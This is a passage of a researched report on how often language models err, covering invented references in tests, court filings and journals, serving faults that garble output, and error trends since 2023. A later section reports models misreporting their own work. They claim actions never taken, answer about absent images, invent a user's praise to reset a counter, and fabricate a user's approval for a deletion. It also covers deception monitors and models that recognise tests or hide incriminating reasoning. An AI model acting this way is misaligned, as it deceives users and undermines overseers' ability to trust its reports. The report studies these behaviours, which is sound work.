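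A reference without a match isn't necessarily invented. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports a hand check of 35 such references from other models. Sixteen were invented, four were real, and 15 remained uncertain. If GPT-5.5's unmatched references were similar, it invented roughly 3% to 6% of its references at high effort, plus any inventions among the possible matches. The difference from Topaz and colleagues' result is unsurprising, because a model that can cite any relevant paper can stick to famous ones, whereas they asked for one reference to fit one sentence. In 50 of their 69 passages, the published reference they had removed was itself invented, so there may have been no obvious paper to cite.

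Rates of invented citations also vary widely in other tests. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and *GhostCite* (2026) found 14% to 95% among 13 models. In *GhostCite*, the rate rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, probably because the models had seen few or no papers from 2025 in training.

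Newer models can also produce more invented references even if each reference is no less reliable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of open models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research mathematics, without internet access. The newer versions cited far more works. The number of invented references per answer grew in every pair, including pairs where the share of references that were invented did not. The paper conjectures that developers now train models to search and cite, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

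### References with web search

Search removes most invented citations. In HalluHard, 6% to 7% of citations to research papers were still wrong or nonexistent with search on. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a similar rate for the default version of ChatGPT-5, which invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) when asked about American orthopaedic guidelines.

The length of the list also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh item on the list. A model that has run out of good matches may invent references to reach the length the user asked for.

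Wrong details are harder to get rid of. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each. All three models had web search, yet only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied heavily on memory. When the models revised their entries against official records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

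Chatbots with search often cite a web address instead of a full reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted an address as invented if it led nowhere and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By that test, ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier invented 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited. Some of these addresses may have belonged to real pages that vanished before anyone archived them.

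The "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reports, had the highest rate. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 had probably never existed. Many of these errors are avoidable. In a separate experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check links before answering, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16% to 0.6%.

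### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, but he also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Most entries involve invented cases, while others involve false quotations or real cases that the filing misrepresented.

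The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to US legal data. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries, including Canada, India and Israel. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

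Invented citations have also appeared in decisions by judges and arbitrators. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that don't exist. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order because of invented and misrepresented cases.

A French news report put the total at 160 on 1 July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026, and the rate did not rise between June and October. Some of the growth comes from Charlotin finding older decisions.

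These numbers don't show how high the error rate is or whether it is rising, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. If three times as many people used it and the share of their filings containing an invented case halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by 50%. The numbers also depend on how closely filings are examined. Opponents and judges who have read about invented citations are more likely to check a citation, and an invented case in a filing that nobody contests may never be discovered.

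The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Stanford CIS looked at 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices and small firms. Those lawyers may check less, but they may also use AI more, or account for most of the lawyers in those courts.

The list is better evidence about which tools can go wrong. Only 117 of the 587 entries for US lawyers name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents. Lawyers who use these tools instead of ChatGPT therefore still have to look up every case.

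Several of the people who count invented references also sell ways to find them, so they gain if the problem looks large. Charlotin offers a reference checker called PelAIkan, which has paid plans, and GPTZero, which scanned the conference papers described below, sells AI detection. This conflict of interest is less worrying than it would be for a hallucination rate from a private test, because anyone can look up a court order or check whether a cited paper exists.

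### Published papers

Scans of journals and conferences have an advantage over Charlotin's list because we know how many papers were checked. The table shows four. The first is GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as described in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The second is the archive study in *GhostCite*. The third is an audit that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, with figures from *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The fourth is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026).

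| Papers | Number checked | Result | Guard against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 100 invented references in 53 papers | People checked every reference the software flagged |
| Eight AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 2,530 suspicious references out of 2.2 million | Filter for text-recognition errors |
| Biomedical papers | about 2.5 million | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers | Identifiers that led to unrelated papers |
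| Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | about 2.5 million | an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 | Subtraction of the rate from before ChatGPT |

The NeurIPS scan covered 4,841 papers, or 92% of those accepted, so it gives a real rate. It found invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1%. The papers in *GhostCite* averaged 39 references each. If that also holds for NeurIPS 2025, about one reference in 1,900 was invented, or 0.05%. Both figures are minimums, because human checks remove false alarms but can't add invented references that the software missed.

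Even so, 0.05% isn't the rate at which models invent references, because most references in these papers presumably didn't come from a model. An invented one reaches print only if an author asks a model for references, the model makes one up and the author doesn't check it:

share invented in print = share supplied by AI × share of those invented × share of inventions missed

The scan can't show whether invented references are rare because authors seldom use AI to find references or because AI seldom invents them. If AI supplied 5% of the references, invented 10% of those, and authors missed 10% of the inventions, the result would be 0.05%. It would be the same if AI supplied 20% and invented 2.5% of those, with authors still missing 10% of the inventions.

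Checking by hand matters a great deal when rates are this low. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) scanned papers on computing education and found 464 candidates for invented references. After conservative manual checks, 30 remained, in 14 papers, a drop of 94%. The 2,530 suspicious references in *GhostCite* may therefore overstate the number that were invented.

The scans all show the problem growing. At SIGCSE, a computing education conference, the number of confirmed invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with an invented reference, half of them at the most recent conference. In the *Lancet* audit, one biomedical paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in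 early 2026. The researchers applied the same check to every year, so closer scrutiny can't explain that tenfold rise. Wider use of AI probably explains much of it. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields where more authors write with AI.

Studies disagree widely about the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references and compared the share with no match before and after ChatGPT appeared, treating the increase as invented. They estimated that in August 2025, 0.2% to 0.4% of references were invented on the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.9% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Articles in their PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 articles. The *Lancet* audit, also based on PubMed Central,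 implies only about 0.3 per 100 articles for 2025, less than a fortieth as many.

Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz and colleagues say the references they flagged had nonexistent titles and identifiers that led to unrelated papers, which suggests that they would have missed an invented reference with no identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method can catch those, but it also counts anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, such as a model garbling the title of a real paper. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but the *Lancet* audit is firmer evidence about any individual reference, because it identifies specific inventions rather than an unexplained increase.

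Peer review doesn't catch many invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there after publication. Moderators at arXiv reject papers with invented references more often than other papers, but about 79% of the invented references get through.

Invented citations may also become harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if nobody can find the works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them. Their check accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows consistent citations of the same title in several papers, so an invented paper would pass as real if enough authors had copied the citation from one another.

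## How often do models produce gibberish or report work they did not do?

Gibberish seems to be rare, and the documented cases mostly come from faults in the software and hardware that run the model. Models more often report work they did not do, such as a search they never ran, and they learn to do this in training. Tests of facts and citations miss gibberish because it contains no claims to look up, and they miss most false reports of work because no web page records what the model did.

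### How a sound model can produce nonsense

Once the model has calculated its probabilities, other software draws the next token and converts its number into text. If either step goes wrong, the output can be nonsense even when the probabilities are sensible. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 98% after "The capital of France is". If a fault dropped the most probable token, the software would have to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 2%.

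One stray word usually does little harm, and Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. But the model calculates each new set of probabilities from all the text so far, including the mistakes. If the fault affects nearly every token, the text soon has no sensible continuation. Repetition similarly makes further repetition more likely, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again.

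ChatGPT's gibberish of February 2024 came from a fault of this kind. OpenAI had made a change meant to improve the service. On certain arrangements of graphics processors, the small programs that run the model's calculations then gave incorrect results, and the software picked slightly wrong token numbers. Neighbouring numbers often stand for unrelated words, so a small error in the number can produce a word that makes no sense in context. 404 Media's *ChatGPT started speaking gibberish* quotes an answer containing "the work of service and any medical today to the field of data". According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024), other answers mixed Spanish with English, used made-up words or kept repeating phrases.

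OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and reported that ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours later. It didn't publish the share of users or answers affected. The fault must have begun somewhat before the investigation, but even if it had garbled every answer for a whole day, that would be less than 0.3% of a year's answers.

### The three Claude faults of 2025

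Anthropic published more detail about the faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. There were three, and they overlapped:

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Tokens that should be rare got high probabilities | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
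| Software sometimes lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September | Not published |

The 16% figure refers to the routing fault, which made answers worse without garbling them, so it isn't a rate of gibberish. The rare-token fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic says only that a small subset of users might have seen the Thai.

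The routing fault still affected about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, who each had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting a small share of messages can affect that many users. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the bad answers were less evenly spread, because the system tended to send a user's next message to the same server as the last one.

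Anthropic had already worked around the lost-token fault in December 2024. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the software has to compare results from several chips to find the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out altogether. In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on the model's setup and how many requests the chips were handling together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

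Anthropic's routine tests didn't pick up the degradation that users were reporting. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. A fault in 0.8% of requests can lower its score by at most 0.8 points, which is well within that margin. Claude can also recover from a stray token, which further hid the damage, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters when it deploys new software, and it plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

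### Gibberish in 2026

One company, Amigo AI, did publish a rate for garbled replies during an incident in January 2026. It runs AI agents for other organisations, and the problem occurred in one of its cloud regions. Pingoru's *Amigo AI incident* (2026) reproduces the company's estimate that about 0.1% of messages there were affected. Amigo first blamed a hardware problem combined with a change in the characters used in its prompts, which altered how the text split into tokens. By 24 January it was still looking for the root cause with its supplier. It eventually ended the problem by moving the affected prompts to GPT-5.1.

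In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok gave some users gibberish. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report about a user who asked for a PDF and got a reply that included "two for planets can practical and often cheese". *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the same report, adds that TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the fault and that it probably affected only a small group. Refreshing the session often helped, but not always.

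Grok's account on X called the fault rare and pointed users to xAI's status page, which showed every service fully operational. The chatbot writes that account's replies, so "rare" isn't a measurement. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, lists the bug as resolved but gives no rate either.

No major chatbot seems to have a regularly published rate of garbled output. Status pages are a poor substitute, as the Grok case illustrates, because they typically track whether a service responds, not whether its answers make sense. The incidents suggest that garbled answers are far less common than factual errors, but these are only the incidents that enough people noticed.

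Companies could probably count garbled answers, since OpenAI has measured a quirk that is much harder to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of answers written in an optional "Nerdy" style, so those answers mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other answers.

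Here the software was picking tokens correctly, and the model had learned its habit of using "goblin" and "gremlin" in training. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the scoring system used to train the Nerdy style tended to give answers with those words higher scores than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to other styles, and OpenAI reinforced it by reusing some of the models' answers as training material. The company dropped the Nerdy style in March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Goblin metaphors aren't false or garbled, but a habit learned this way can last for several generations of models, while engineers can often fix a fault in the token-picking software within hours or days.

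### Searches that never ran and images that weren't there

Training can also teach a model to misreport its own work. If a grader sees only the final answer and can't tell whether the model did the work it reported, a convincing false report gets the same reward as a true one. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken, called unfinished tasks complete or made up past experiences.

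OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. In some, a web browser or other tool returned only errors. In others, the user asked about an image that wasn't attached, or a programming task needed network access that the model didn't have. OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations. The last row of the table comes from AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether models decline questions that have no answer or lack necessary information.

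| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answer when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answer about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive report on a coding task | 47% | 17% |
| Failed to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% |

The missing-image test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The model o3 gave deceptive answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions, presumably because it had learned in training that chart questions have answers.

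Failures fell by about 80% to 90% with broken tools and missing images, situations OpenAI had trained for, but by only about a sixth on AbstentionBench, where it had done no such training. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions and may be harder, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that gpt-5-thinking learned a general habit of admitting what it can't do.

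Newer OpenAI models have improved further on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. On coding tasks, Sol's final reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's. The test counts false statements about completed actions, tool access, checks and work still running in the background. In a second test, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

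OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour, and warns that the rates won't match those in real use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour. In the search test, a model that answers correctly from memory fails if it doesn't mention the missing tool, even if it never claims to have searched. Users can't tell from a ratio how often to expect the problem, because a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%.

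Anthropic's tests also found very high rates in early 2026 and much lower ones soon afterwards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a prompt called for a tool the model didn't have, Mythos Preview made something up in 15.2% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a fake command and a fake result, as if they had really queried a database. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview made something up 6.2% of the time.

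The gap is even wider for reports on code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card for a dishonest summary rate of 4.6% for the new model, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How common are false reports outside these tests?

Tools seldom break, and users usually remember to attach the image. If browsing failed in 1% of conversations, o3's 61% rate of false reports in those cases would add only 0.6 percentage points to its overall rate. To measure how often the problem occurs in practice, OpenAI ran an automated monitor on the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

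These percentages cover more than false reports of work, because OpenAI defines deception as any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Some of the cases are minor. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, where the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required them, but it often had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI's later deployment simulations also track several kinds of false report, again with a grader that can read the model's reasoning.

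On a set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were right (its precision) and that it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). If both figures held in ordinary use, the false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%.

But precision depends on how common deception is in the test set, and OpenAI doesn't report that. If half of the test conversations had been deceptive, a monitor with 81% precision and 84% recall would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 20% of responses in real conversations, but it flagged 2.1%. So either the test set contained few deceptive conversations or its honest ones were unusually hard to judge. If the honest ones were unusually hard to judge, the share of flags that are false alarms in real use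 could be quite different from 19%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how often a model's final account of a training task contradicted what it had done. On tasks that all the compared models had trained on, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier used to detect these contradictions flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The tasks come from training, where Anthropic chooses the mix, rather than from users.

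The same models therefore have very different rates depending on where the testers looked:

| Model | Test meant to provoke the problem | Wider sample |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61%, broken tools | 4.8% of representative responses |
| gpt-5-thinking | 11%, broken tools | 2.1% of representative responses |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74%, missing tool | 0.59% of training tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65%, code summaries | 0.46% of training tasks |

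We can't use the wider samples to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts deception broadly and Anthropic counts only plain contradictions. Within each company, newer models did better both in these samples and on tests meant to provoke the failures. The improvement can be smaller in ordinary use than on such tests, though. With broken tools, gpt-5-thinking's deception rate was less than a fifth of o3's, but in representative conversations it was a little under half of o3's.

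Anthropic also found some false reports by Fable 5.1 when monitoring how its own staff use Claude. In one case, the model had to count alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter, claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!" In another, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found these kinds of behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, but this is not the overall rate of false reports, because Anthropic was mainly looking for models that got around restrictions.

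Some of the recent progress may be overstated, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to misrepresent files or to call unfinished work complete. Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that such signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit sessions. For Mythos 5.2 the share was 43%. Anthropic has published little about whether those choices made the models look more or less honest.

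OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitor reads that reasoning, so it could flag fewer of Astra's answers even if just as many were deceptive. This problem affects the coding and search tests less, because they check the final message for misleading statements or omissions.

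## Have errors become rarer since 2023?

The best evidence comes from giving successive models the same test, with the same grader and settings. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT, all based on GPT-3.5, on nine sets of questions. OpenAI designed the questions to provoke mistakes in subjects such as history, mathematics, code and business. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with a person's ideal answer. GPT-4's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model's, with significant gains in every subject.

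OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, gives the gain as 40%. If this figure and the 19-point gain describe the same results, accuracy rose from about 48% to 67%, because 19 is about 40% of 48. The share of inaccurate answers then fell from about 52% to 33%, a drop of a little over a third.

The comparison probably overstates GPT-4's advantage somewhat. In the model's system card, OpenAI also reports a 19-point gain at avoiding false statements about the world, and says that the test used real answers flagged as not factual. Those answers presumably came from earlier models, so the test would have concentrated on questions that GPT-3.5 was known to get wrong. The card reports a larger gain, 29 points, at avoiding faithfulness errors, but GPT-4 was one of the graders for that test, alongside people.

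Much of the early progress seems to have come from post-training. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining but clearly better after post-training. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data contained the test's questions.

A week after the launch, NewsGuard reported a result that seemed to contradict OpenAI's. It used leading prompts to get the models to write false news stories, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI tool prone to spreading misinformation than GPT-3.5* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced all 100 stories and GPT-3.5 produced 80. GPT-4 also added fewer disclaimers. Both results can be true because OpenAI tested whether a model answers correctly, while NewsGuard tested whether it will write a falsehood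 when a user steers it towards one. A model that follows instructions better can improve on the first test and do worse on the second.

### The setback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models that gave more false answers than their predecessor on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people, based on public facts. OpenAI (2025) reported error rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The last three columns of the table follow from the published figures, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

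| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Errors per attempted answer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

By this calculation, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

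OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. For o3, it pointed to the model's tendency to make more claims, but it didn't explain that tendency and wrote that the cause needed more research. A plausible explanation is training that rewards only right answers. When Wei and colleagues trained a small Llama model that way, it stopped abstaining altogether. OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for o3, so this is a guess. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because o1 is a reasoning model too.

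The result made headlines, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that it deserved them, pointing out that OpenAI had shared almost nothing about how PersonQA works. The gap was also much smaller on the public SimpleQA test, where o3 got 51% wrong and o1 got 44%. But the problem also appeared on prompts from ChatGPT, where o3 made a major error slightly more often than the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering.

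Later reasoning models reversed the setback on some tests, but only barely on others. On ChatGPT prompts with search, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made major errors less than a quarter as often as o3. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking got 13% fewer questions wrong than o3 (40% against 46%). In the April results, o1 had got 14% fewer wrong than o3, so gpt-5-thinking's error rate on this test was only about as low as o1's. The small models improved much more, mainly by declining to answer more often.

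OpenAI's models also kept guessing for another year. Their guess rate on AA-Omniscience was already high when Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5, and it then rose further. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen sharply with GPT-6 Astra.

### Which series allow a comparison?

Few tests have run long enough in the same form to show a trend. The table gives the first and last comparable values for those that have. Some of these comparisons come from a single round in which researchers tested older and newer models side by side.

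| Series | What it measures | First value | Last value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's old set | Summaries of short articles that add or change something | 1.8%, GPT-4 (released 2023) | 1.4%, GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Almost flat |
| AA-Omniscience v1, all questions | Wrong answers from memory, Anthropic | 31%, Claude Opus 4.1 (Nov 2025) | 24%, Claude Fable 5.1 (Sep 2026) | Down |
| AA-Omniscience v1, guess rate | Guesses when the model lacks the right answer, Anthropic | 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 (Nov 2025) | 73%, Claude Fable 5.1 (Sep 2026) | Up |
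| AA-Omniscience v1, guess rate | The same, OpenAI | 81%, GPT-5 (Nov 2025) | 51%, GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Down |
| ChatGPT prompts, August 2025 test | Answers with a major error, search on | 22.0%, o3 (released Apr 2025) | 4.8%, gpt-5-thinking (Aug 2025) | Down |
| ChatGPT prompts, December 2025 test | The same, in a later version of the test | 7.3%, GPT-5 Thinking (released Aug 2025) | 5.8%, GPT-5.2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | Down |
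| References on 42 topics | References that don't exist | 55%, GPT-3.5 (2023) | 18%, GPT-4 (2023) | Down |
| References for biomedical passages | The same, on a harder task | About 60%, 21 models from before 2026 | 35%, five models from 2026 | Down |
| NewsGuard's audits | False news claims that ten chatbots repeated | 18% (Aug 2024) | 35% (Aug 2025) | Up |

The 60% is calculated from Topaz and colleagues' results. They found invented references in 55% of responses from all 26 models and 35% of those from the five newest, so the rate for the other 21 is about 60% if every model gave the same number of responses. Results from different tests, such as the two reference tests, can't be combined into one trend. Comparing GPT-4's 18% from 2023 with the 35% for the models of 2026 would suggest that the problem had nearly doubled, although each test showed a large improvement.

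TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports figures from Vectara's leaderboard, where every model summarised the same set of about 1,000 articles. GPT-4 hallucinated in roughly 18 summaries and GPT-5 in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's lowest hallucination rate was 0.8%, by the reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-4 already made few errors on this test, so later models had little room to improve.

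OpenAI's two tests on ChatGPT prompts can be linked, as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. In August, gpt-5-thinking gave 22% as many answers with a major error as o3 did. In December, GPT-5.2 gave 79% as many as GPT-5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 17%, so GPT-5.2 would give about a sixth as many such answers as o3 on the same prompts. This assumes that the ratios would be similar in both versions of the test, which is more plausible than assuming that the error rates would be.

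### Why the lines go in different directions

How many questions a model gets wrong depends on how often it lacks the right answer and how often it guesses in those cases. The share of questions that models can answer correctly has risen quickly. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the highest accuracy rose from 39% at the benchmark's launch to 67% in early September 2026, and the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44, according to results that Jackson and colleagues' firm published at the time.

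Models from some companies now guess more often when they don't know the answer, while models from others guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 24% of the questions, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus guessed on 48% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. If Fable had guessed at the same rate on the 33% it couldn't answer correctly, it would have been wrong on about 16% of all the questions. Fable's greater knowledge would have roughly halved the error rate, but its more frequent guessing cancelled about half of that gain.

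The error rate in NewsGuard's audits also rose in large part because models now decline to answer less often. Error rates fell the most in the tests on ChatGPT prompts, probably because search supplies many of the facts a model lacks and newer models use search better.

### What breaks a trend line

Testers often change their methods for good reasons, but a change can look like progress or decline in the models. These are the most common breaks:

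- **A replaced dataset.** Vectara switched to longer articles in November 2025, and GPT-5's rate went from 1.4% to more than 10%.
- **A new grader.** Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience on 6 August.
- **Search turned on by default.** With search, gpt-5-thinking gets about 95% of SimpleQA right, compared with 55% from memory.
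- **Fewer refusals.** NewsGuard's chatbots stopped declining questions, so more of their answers could be wrong.
- **Harder questions.** Artificial Analysis dropped questions that most models had solved from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, and most scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

The grader change affects the AA-Omniscience rows in the table because their first values come from the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis found that the August change, which also covered two other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its overall index. AA-Omniscience was only one part of that index, so its scores may have moved more. A new grader is unlikely to explain a rise from 4.8 to 44.

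The same model can get different results on the same test. OpenAI reported that o3 got 51% of SimpleQA wrong in April 2025 and 46% in August. For o4-mini, the figure fell from 79% to 75%. Updates to the models may explain these drops, but o3's five-point drop is almost as large as the six-point difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking in August. Comparing o3's April figure with gpt-5-thinking's August figure would give an 11-point improvement, nearly twice what OpenAI found when it ran the two models together.

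### More able, but still guessing

Models' general ability has risen much faster than their restraint. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions experts wrote to be hard for AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-4o about 129 in May 2024. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

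GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the contrast. It solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). But when it didn't answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues had measured the same rate for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is far weaker at almost everything. Astra is still wrong less often, because it answers more questions correctly.

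A model can check a step in a proof by working through it again, but reasoning won't produce a county name it never learned. More knowledge can also make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 post, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of the language has to work out how confident it should be. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest guess rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%.

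### Is the problem fading?

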